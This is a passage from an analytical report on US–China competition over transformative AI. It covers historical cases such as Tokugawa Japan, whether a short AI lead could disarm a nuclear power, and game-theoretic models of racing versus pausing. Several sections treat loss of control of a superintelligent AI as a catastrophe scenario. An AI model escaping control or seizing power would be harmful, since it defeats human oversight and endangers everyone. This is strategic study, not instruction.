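### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

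Dafoe's main historical example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. The story is best known from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, Japanese gunsmiths improved on the European musket, guns had prevailed over swords by 1575, and after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years. The reviewer called this history's one successful attempt to turn back the clock. Dafoe goes further than the reviewer, saying that the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place, paid them not to make guns, and so lost the technology.

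*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) reports that Japanese historians reject much of Perrin's account, objecting that it has no basis in the archives. The 1588 order to disarm the peasants mostly regulated who could carry swords in public, and many villagers kept their guns. In part of the Kumamoto domain, peasants owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, after guns had supposedly vanished. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200.

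Japanese peasants mainly used guns against boar, deer and other animals that damaged crops. Warriors kept guns too. The lord of Mibu, a small domain, had to have 80 ready in case the shogun went to war. But the gun declined as a weapon of war. Orders to gunsmiths fell steeply in the second half of the seventeenth century, and for two centuries Japanese armies made little effort to match the improvements in European artillery.

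This smaller claim is enough for Dafoe's purpose and fits his theory. The Tokugawa had beaten their last serious rivals at home by 1615, and no foreign power threatened to invade. They had more reason to fear armed lords within Japan than a European fleet. The sea also protected Japan. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a country on the Asian steppe could hardly have fallen so far behind safely.

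In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam warships to demand that Japan open to trade, and promised to come back with more. The shogunate lifted its old ban on building large ships and began to buy modern weapons. Its opponents overthrew it in 1868. The new government began copying Western industry and armies, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia.

Japanese officials had good evidence that they were behind the West twelve years before Perry's ships arrived in 1853. After Britain's victories over China in the Opium War, a gunnery expert named Takashima Shūhan warned the shogunate and demonstrated Western artillery near the capital in 1841. The authorities soon arrested him on charges brought by his enemies and released him only in 1853. Officials did little about the threat in the meantime, and imitation became urgent only after Perry arrived.

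The case is weaker evidence than it looks. Dafoe chose it because it is unusually clean, and he says most cases are not. *Guns and Government* (2017), which compares Europe and Japan, argues that determinist accounts of gunpowder are popular partly because they are simple. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979) doubted from the start that a closed country at peace could prove that technology can be controlled. That is a fair objection to Perrin, but it also limits how much support the strong claim can draw from Japan. The Tokugawa faced no close rival for most of the period and had not promised anyone that they would neglect their guns, so their case shows what happens without competitive pressure. It does not show whether two powers that fear each other could agree to hold back.

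### How rarely backward states disappear

Perry's arrival ended the Tokugawa regime, but Japan survived as a state. This matters for the argument that rivalry spreads technology by eliminating states that fail to adopt it, because that argument requires some states to disappear. Waltz conceded in 1979 that few states disappear, although many firms do.

About half the countries that existed in 1816 no longer do, so elimination was once a real danger. But Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that geography explains much of which ones disappeared. The most vulnerable were buffer states, which lay between two rivals that each feared the other would seize them. Poland disappeared in the eighteenth century because Russia, Prussia and Austria surrounded it, and better muskets would probably not have saved it. If states die mainly because of where they are, the survivors need not be the ones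 that adopted the best technology.

This kind of state death has become rare since 1945, which Fazal attributes to a norm against conquest, backed by American power. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States restored it within seven months. Costa Rica has survived without an army since the late 1940s. The Soviet Union is the only great power to have disappeared since 1945, and it broke up from within while it had thousands of nuclear weapons. It had kept up in arms but fallen behind in almost everything else, which fits the economic half of Dafoe's theory better than the military half.

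A state that survives can still lose territory, influence or its government, and rulers who expect to be overthrown after a defeat will take little comfort in their state's survival. The norm against conquest also depends on powerful states continuing to defend it. If superintelligence let one state disarm all the others, the record since 1945 would be a poor guide. Anyone who predicts that states lagging in AI will be eliminated has to rely on that possibility, because recent history gives the prediction little support.

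### Why governments fail to copy what they can see

Governments often know that an innovation works and still do not adopt it, which Michael Horowitz identified in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) as a weakness in the imitation argument. His adoption-capacity theory explains this by the financial and organisational demands of adoption. The financial demands depend on how much the innovation costs and whether civilian industry already makes most of what it needs. The organisational demands depend on how far the armed forces must change their training, their careers and their idea of what they are for.

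Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and major organizational change. By the end of 1942, every navy had seen what carriers could do in the Pacific. Very few went on to operate large ones, because a navy needed trained pilots, deck crews and escorts as well as the ship, and its senior officers had to accept that battleships were no longer the most important warships. The Soviet Union relied for decades on submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. China commissioned its first carrier in 2012, seventy years after the Battle of Midway.

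Money is not always the obstacle. Horowitz also studied suicide bombing, which is cheap but requires a particular kind of organisation. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA had seen others use it, but they were older groups with settled methods and did not adopt it.

Domestic groups that lose from a new technology can also block its adoption. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbies account for half of the variation in how technologies spread. In Sweden, large landowners kept opposing railways for decades after the state began building them.

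Horowitz shows that fear alone does not make states adopt a new technology. A frightened government can instead look for a countermeasure, ally with a state that has the weapon, or withdraw from the contest. His theory does not refute the strong claim, however, because a navy that cannot afford carriers is not showing restraint.

The United States and China can both afford advanced AI, so organisational barriers may matter more to them than financial ones. A company can supply a ministry with a capable model quickly, but the ministry has to decide which judgements to delegate to it, who answers for its errors and which departments lose staff. Jeffrey Ding makes a similar point about general-purpose technologies, whose benefits come from wide use. Two governments could therefore obtain equally good systems and gain very different amounts of power from them.

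### What competition leaves open

Rivalry pushes states towards useful technology, more strongly when the threat is close and the advantage is clear. But states often still have a choice about the form the technology takes. Sweden's government built the country's main railway lines, while private companies built Britain's. Dafoe gives the example of British electricity, which came from local suppliers for decades, in keeping with the country's preference for local control. Britain moved to a national grid only when the cost of the old arrangement became excessive.

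Strong competition can produce opposite institutions. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* argues that such competition creates large, decentralised empires in thinly settled regions and large, centralised states in crowded ones. A government that says competition requires it to centralise control of AI therefore needs evidence for that claim beyond evidence that competition is strong.

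On Dafoe's theory, competition likewise penalises a safeguard only to the extent that it makes a state weaker. Seat belts, his example of a safety technology, do not make a car slower. Rivalry may even favour safeguards that make an AI system more obedient. A test that delays a system by six months is harder to justify if a rival skips it, and how much harder depends on what the rival could do in that time.

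## How much power transformative AI would give the state that has it first

Suppose the United States holds back an AI system for six months of testing and China does not. How much the delay hurts the United States depends on what a state can do with a short lead, and some writers think it could take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes on the relevant chapter, Katja Grace (2014) gives his definition of a decisive strategic advantage as technological and general superiority sufficient for complete world domination. A state with this advantage could impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.

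The realist argument doesn't require transformative AI to give a state a decisive advantage, since states also compete for modest ones. But the strong claim is most plausible if the advantage is decisive, because a rival that broke its promise could then subjugate the other state.

### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for such an advantage in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. His argument has four links:

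1. AI systems take over AI research, which speeds it up.
2. The country where this happens first pulls away from the others.
3. It turns its better AI into better weapons before they catch up.
4. Those weapons let it destroy or block its rivals' nuclear forces.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, his main illustration. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, destroying more than 3,000 tanks and losing 31. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if progress in AI were very fast.

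The comparison supports the third link better than the fourth. Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to threaten American cities. The coalition had also already deployed its advanced weapons, with crews who had trained on them for years, whereas a country that has just built a superintelligence can only design such weapons.

### How a short lead could widen

Fast progress doesn't by itself widen a lead. Suppose AI doubles in capability every four months in two countries, and one is four months ahead. Its best system is twice as capable as the other's. A year later both have improved eightfold, and the leader's system is still twice as capable. If the lead is *L* months and the doubling time is *d* months, then

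capability ratio = 2^(*L*/*d*)

and the ratio stays the same as long as *L* and *d* do.

The ratio grows if the leader speeds up first. Suppose the leader's AI starts doing most of its AI research, and its doubling time drops to one month. Over the next four months the leader's AI doubles four times and the follower's doubles once, so the ratio rises from 2 to 16. If the follower then speeds up equally, the ratio stays at 16, although the lead is still only four months. With a doubling time of one week, a four-month lead would mean a ratio of more than 100,000. This is why Bostrom thought a project just behind the leader could be far inferior by the time the leader reached superintelligence.

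Nobody knows whether AI research will accelerate that much. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible, because AI agents now do much of the programming in AI engineering. In the 2023 survey they cite, more than half of experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But researchers also need chips to run experiments, and automating the researchers does not produce more chips. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Grace quotes, spent nine years in AI research and never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. If progress comes from getting many details right, a sudden leap by one country is less likely.

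In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI improved gradually. He called this one argument among many and, after criticism, promised a much-improved version.

### Copying the leader

In practice, followers copy the leader's discoveries, whereas the arithmetic above assumes that each country makes its own. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and so meets less wind. The companies can train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and pick up ideas from publications, gossip or spies.

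ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States in AI, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not copy American work. If capability doubles every four months, copying reduces the American advantage from about tenfold to about threefold.

Aschenbrenner recognized this weakness in his own argument. He thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their key methods, or even their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A thief with the weights of an automated AI researcher could start its own period of rapid progress. Rendall and colleagues report that some writers expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

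Copying will not always work so well. A company that keeps its best system for internal use gives its rivals no outputs to train on, and it has the most reason to keep the system private when it is speeding up the company's own research. Spies might still steal the weights, but running the model takes chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so it could run roughly 16 copies of the same model for each Chinese one.

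A country that progresses by copying slows down when there is less to copy. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The leader would then lose less of its lead by slowing down than the race argument assumes. This holds only while the follower is behind, and Chinese companies could still make discoveries of their own.

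### The measured gap in 2026

By late 2026, the most useful estimates put China about half a year behind the United States. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a gap of six to seven months between China's GLM 5.3 and American company Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Similarly, 80,000 Hours reports that on dozens of tests, the best Chinese models scored about as well as American ones had six and a half months earlier. This lag is not the time China needs to catch up, because American models keep improving.

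In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were three to six months behind the best models. Many open-weight models are Chinese, but the estimate compares open and closed models rather than countries. Tom's Hardware also gives a projection that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind as Chinese companies lose access to foreign computing power and find distillation harder.

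Other measures give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. But in late November, the best American public model scored 65 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese one scored 47, a gap of 28%.

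These percentages do not show that China suddenly fell behind in the autumn, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did worse. American companies had also released much better models, however. The percentage gap also depends heavily on how hard the test is. If one model answers 97 questions out of 100 correctly and another answers 94, the gap is about 3%, but the second makes twice as many mistakes. Harder questions might reveal a much larger difference. A gap in months is easier to interpret, though it too depends on which tests the researchers choose.

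These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. A company or government that kept its best system secret could be further ahead than the comparisons show.

### A capability ratio is not a power ratio

A country's power is not proportional to the capability of its AI, so a country whose models score 6% lower is not 6% weaker. If capability means the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, doubling it lets the model do tasks twice as long, which may or may not help an army. Some military problems also have thresholds. A system that can almost find a submarine is of little use, but a slightly better one might be very valuable.

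In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much faster research could matter with a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. In the scenario, before the last of them first went to sea, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of where it was otherwise expected to be when that submarine retired.

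But the example concerns the pace of science, while an advantage over a rival depends on the gap between the two countries. If research is ten times faster in both countries, a six-month lead is equivalent to five years of research at the ordinary pace. The coalition's lead in the Gulf War was equivalent to 20 to 30 years. For a six-month lead to match even the lower figure, research would have to be 40 times faster. Aschenbrenner's description of a century of military progress in under a decade implies a speed-up of somewhat more than ten times, which fits his lead of two or three years. He also suggests that a lead of months might be enough, but that would require a much greater speed-up, or an early weapon so effective that the leader needs little else.

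A state also has to turn research into equipment that its soldiers can use, and the organisational barriers Horowitz described apply here too. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a military unable to absorb AI would be like someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* (2023) that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, the steam engine and the computer, affect military power broadly, slowly and largely through industry. These technologies keep improving and need changes in other technologies to be fully useful. Engineers had the electric dynamo in 1866 and the transformer in 1886, but armed forces took decades to spread electricity through their communications, fortifications, transport and weapon controls. Much of electricity's military benefit came from allowing factories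 to produce more.

Russia gained little from being first with one use of electricity. Its military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but the country had too few electrical engineers and factories to exploit electricity as fully as Britain did. Russia kept pace with Britain in adopting submarines, a narrower technology that depended less on the rest of the economy. A general reluctance to modernise therefore probably does not fully explain its difficulty with electricity.

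If AI follows this pattern, a government should worry less about which country builds the best model and more about which one has the engineers, power stations and companies to use it widely. The most widely used model may not be the best one. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), an article from Bloomberg Businessweek, describes a test in which several models built the same online coffee shop. Most produced fully working sites, and the work cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with the Chinese model Kimi K3. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese models. An army might gain more power from many cheap systems than from a few excellent ones.

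The follower may not catch up even when diffusion is slow. Ding and Dafoe think general-purpose technologies can entrench the advantage of a country that already has strong industry, whereas other scholars had expected these technologies to narrow military gaps because they spread through commerce. Slow diffusion gives that country time to use its advantage and its rivals time to respond.

AI might also break the pattern, because a sufficiently capable AI might redesign the factories that use it and train their workers, which electric motors could not do. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build more robot factories and the leading economy to grow by tens of percent a year. An economy growing at 30% a year would be about ten times as large after a decade as a rival that started at the same size and grew at 3%. That growth would still require land and electricity for the factories.

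Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed to Grace's notes, had another reason to doubt that an AI project would gain a decisive advantage. New technologies usually spread, and a team with a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to the idea that a small company could take over the world, but a weaker one for a superpower, because a country that produces a quarter of the world's output needs to become only three times as productive to match everyone else combined.

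### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Even a state with an economy of that size might be unable to coerce a nuclear-armed rival. James Fearon makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still has not been able to make it disarm. Fearon suggests that a great-power conflict before nuclear weapons was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

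To escape this situation, the leader in AI would need to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used or intercept nearly all of them. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

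A disarming strike would have to work almost perfectly the first time. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten, and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. The attacker would also have to deal with bombers, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same moment. Fearon points out that nobody could rehearse such an operation against the real target, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate the odds of success. The defender can make the problem harder by using decoys or moving its forces at random.

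But the chances may not be independent, since a new sensor that made the oceans transparent would expose all ten submarines together. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could then keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of an enemy navy.

Disabling a rival's command systems would be no more reliable. Governments already keep nuclear systems largely disconnected from outside networks. They could isolate them further and protect the remaining radio links with printed tables of random codes. The effects of a successful attack would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored control.

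Missile defence has a different weakness because nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles. A state that expected its rival to build a perfect shield could smuggle small bombs into the rival's territory or leave underwater vehicles near its ports. Governments fail to keep out drugs, and Fearon sees no reason to expect them to do much better with bombs unless AI gave them something close to mind control.

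His argument holds only for a state that prepares well and in time. A state can disconnect a computer quickly, but it needs many years to build a new kind of submarine, and the state leading in AI might strike before then if it moved fast enough. China has far fewer missile submarines than the United States, so it starts with less room for error. Some countermeasures are also frightening, such as hiding bombs in foreign cities, which would keep retaliation credible but make an accident or a theft more likely.

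Fearon thinks AI could still help in war by improving the targeting of ordinary weapons. The first state to exploit it might seize territory that its rival did not value enough to risk nuclear war. Taiwan is the obvious worry, though he guesses that better targeting would help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground. Such an advantage would be a strong reason to want AI, but it would leave the other great powers independent.

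Rendall and colleagues argue that Fearon is too quick to set superintelligence aside. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of, and they answer that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. People had no idea of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Humans trying to work out whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

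If people can't foresee what a superintelligence could do, they have good reason to doubt Fearon's confidence that AI will leave nuclear deterrence intact. But this doesn't support Aschenbrenner's confidence that AI will undermine deterrence, because they also can't know that a superintelligence would find every submarine. Fearon adds that if we assume AI could have any power that physics allows, racing to build it makes little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. The more urgent question is whether a superintelligence would obey people.

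### Acting on a belief

A government that believes a rival could gain a decisive advantage may act on that belief even if it is wrong. Russia developed Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead, partly because it worried about American missile defences. Those defences could not have stopped a full-scale Russian attack, but Russia was preparing for the possibility that they would improve. The United States now has another Russian weapon to worry about.

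Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that peace between AI powers depends less on how close anyone is to AGI than on what leaders believe about it. Leaders who expect to lose everything if a rival wins may consider attacking the rival's AI programme first.

American anxiety about China doesn't closely follow the measured gap between the two countries' AI models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones, and the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently tested months behind since then, while Americans have kept describing China as catching up. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down safely, nobody had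 a clear answer. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

A government can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a real advantage. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. If a government races for a decisive advantage that does not exist, rivalry only partly explains why, because officials also had to be persuaded that the advantage was real. That belief is hard to disprove, since the only conclusive test of whether AI can disarm a nuclear power is to try it.

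## When racing for AI is in a state's interest and when it is not

A state that wins a race to superintelligence and then loses control of it may be worse off than if it had come second. The popular case for racing mostly leaves out this risk. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, summarizes that case as the belief that a rival will build the technology if we don't, and that this would be worse. Whether the belief justifies racing depends on how bad each outcome would be and how much racing changes its likelihood. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is one way to work this out.

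### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or to pause. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting some loss of safety, and pausing means delaying development until safety work has caught up. In the tables below, higher numbers are better and the American payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
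|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3 by pausing. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking its word even when it is certain the other will keep to the deal.

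Now reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2:

| Trust dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state now does best by doing what the other does. It is an equilibrium for both to pause, and also for both to race, because in either case neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks the other is more likely than not to pause. Promises and inspections can therefore affect whether states race, because they change what each expects the other to do.

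Much of the dispute about racing is over how well a state does if it races alone. The strong claim holds only if that state does better than it would if both paused.

### A worked example

In an example made up for this report, two states are equally capable. A safe win is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both pause, the contest goes on slowly and safely and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe. Each racing state adds an independent 15% risk of losing control of its AI, which would mean a loss of *C* for each state. The 15% figure comes from a published model discussed later.

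When one state races, it has an 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of catastrophe. When both race, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, and each wins half the time. The remaining 27.75% is the chance of catastrophe. The payoffs to one state are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| **State races** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.36125 − 0.2775*C* |

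Loss of control over AI would harm every state, so a rival's accident would still harm a state that had paused. This is the main difference from an ordinary arms race, in which a state benefits when its rival's weapon fails.

Against a pausing rival, racing is better if 0.85 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.5, which is true when *C* is below about 2.33. Against a racing rival, it is better if 0.36125 − 0.2775*C* is more than −0.15*C*, which is true when *C* is below about 2.83. This gives three ranges:

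- Below 2.33, racing dominates. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 2.33 and 2.83, each state wants to do what the other does, so trust decides.
- Above 2.83, pausing dominates. A state should pause even while its rival races, because joining in would add more danger than the chance of winning is worth.

If *C* is 1, a state can expect 0.70 from racing alone, more than the 0.5 it can expect if both pause. So both race, and each can expect only about 0.08, with a 28% chance of catastrophe. If *C* is 2.5, a state should pause only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will.

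### What losing would mean

A government that expects a victorious rival to subjugate it would not put the value of losing at 0. One that expects to share in the winner's medicines and economic growth wouldn't either. Changing this value moves both thresholds a long way:

| Value of losing | Racing dominates if *C* is below | Pausing dominates if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (subjugation) | 5.67 | 6.67 |
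| 0 | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| 0.5 (a share of the benefits) | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Every row follows from the rule that racing dominates unless the drop from losing to catastrophe is at least 2.33 times the drop from winning to losing. A government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction sees no drop from one to the other, so it races however dangerous the technology is. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who could not bear to fall behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

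How bad losing would be depends on whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would keep the loser independent, defeat is closer to the bottom row than to the top one, and a fairly small loss from catastrophe is enough to make pausing worthwhile.

Whether racing is in a state's interest also depends on whether the pause is temporary or permanent. In the worked example, a pause only postpones the contest, so one side still loses eventually. Suppose instead that both states agree never to build superintelligence, and that each values the present situation at 0.5. Suppose also that one government considers defeat and catastrophe equally bad and values each at −*C*. If its rival keeps the agreement, racing has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is worse than the present when *C* is above 2.33. If its rival races, pausing leads to either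 defeat or catastrophe, so it races too. When *C* is above 2.33, a permanent pause therefore puts this government in a trust dilemma, even though it would always race under a temporary one.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine this kind of lasting restraint in *The Manhattan Trap*, and so conclude that states face a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that these assumptions give a rival good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They add that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control. Even an obedient system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to overthrow American democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would do better holding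 back together than racing alone.

They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine, which supports their view that verification "could be far from perfect". In another of their examples, an American government builds a superintelligence because it is 90% sure that it can control one, thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers a Chinese success as bad as a loss of control. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint. How reliable verification must be therefore depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

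### Whether a second racer adds danger

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, built a simpler model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development, and exactly one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. Accelerating alone is therefore worthwhile if

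(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and accelerating raises the chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The gain from accelerating is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If *c* is less than 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 2, they are in a coordination game, in which joint caution and joint racing are both equilibria.

Joint racing remains an equilibrium in this model even if *c* is enormous, because Abraham and her co-authors assume that both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates. The other country therefore adds no danger by joining in. In the worked example, by contrast, a second racer raises the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 28%, so pausing can be best even when the other country races. Which assumption is better depends on how a catastrophe would happen. Every additional racer adds danger if any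 careless project could cause a disaster, but only the winner's care matters if the first superintelligence determines the outcome.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. Let *G* be the net gain from accelerating alone when AGI arrives, *R* the extra return that caution earns in each round before then, and *p* the chance that a round passes without AGI. If each country sticks to one policy, joint caution is stable when

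*G*(1 − *p*)/*p* < *R*

If *G* is 1 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a state has to earn only 0.11 more per round from caution than from speed. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more. An agreement should therefore be easier to keep while AGI still seems distant. This holds only if states earn more from caution before AGI arrives, which is doubtful when companies win customers by releasing better models sooner. If states earn more from speed, *R* is negative, and a longer wait for AGI does not make racing less tempting.

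A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also considers risks that accumulate as AI develops, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that much of this work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

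A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk of disaster at zero if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows the other's.

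A team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting safety, while making its own success more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has much less to lose by cutting safety. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. But when enmity is low and safety cuts make a large difference to who wins, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. In all cases, teams are safest when they know no team's capability, including their own.

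More competitors usually increase the risk. With *μ* still at 2, an enmity of 1 and no team having any information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. Halving the enmity lowers the five-team risk to 20%.

The model's result about information applies to knowing who is ahead, so it doesn't necessarily count against all openness between rivals. In a trust dilemma, each government needs to know instead whether the other is keeping its promise. An inspection that revealed both could reassure a government that its rival was pausing but also alarm it about how close that rival was.

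### Leaders and laggards

The worked example and the RAND model treat the two states as equals, but the United States is ahead of China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for a gap. Their two states either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause, with no risk. A racer gains speed, which improves its chances without guaranteeing victory. The model also includes how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain everyone is about whether and how superintelligence can be built. It has four possible outcomes:

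| Outcome | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause | Catastrophe would cost so much that racing isn't worth it for either |
| **Preemption** | Both race | Each fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to |
| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader can probably win safely, while the laggard needs speed to catch up |

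For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, their formulas make racing dominant when *C* is below about 1.6 and pausing dominant when it is above about 8.9. Trust matters over a much wider range of *C* than in the worked example because only the winner's care affects the chance of catastrophe. A state that joins its rival in racing raises its own chance of winning from 18% to 50%, but raises the chance of catastrophe only from 12% to 15%. When the technology is more uncertain, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed is then less certain to bring success.

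Subversion is the awkward outcome for the United States. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states took equal care, and *C* is 2. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance from 12% to 38%, which is worth the danger. The leader still does better to keep pausing, because racing would raise the chance of catastrophe from about 6% to 15%. Pausing can therefore be the leader's best choice even as it faces a growing danger from a rival that has good reason, in its own terms, to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency, though an idealised experiment is weak evidence about governments.

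Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race for a healthy lead and then give up part of it to work on safety. The model gives this some support, because a leader far enough ahead can pause without being overtaken. But Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would let the United States get that far ahead without starting a war. He also assumed that Washington, once ahead, would want to use its lead for safety.

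### Where the 15% comes from

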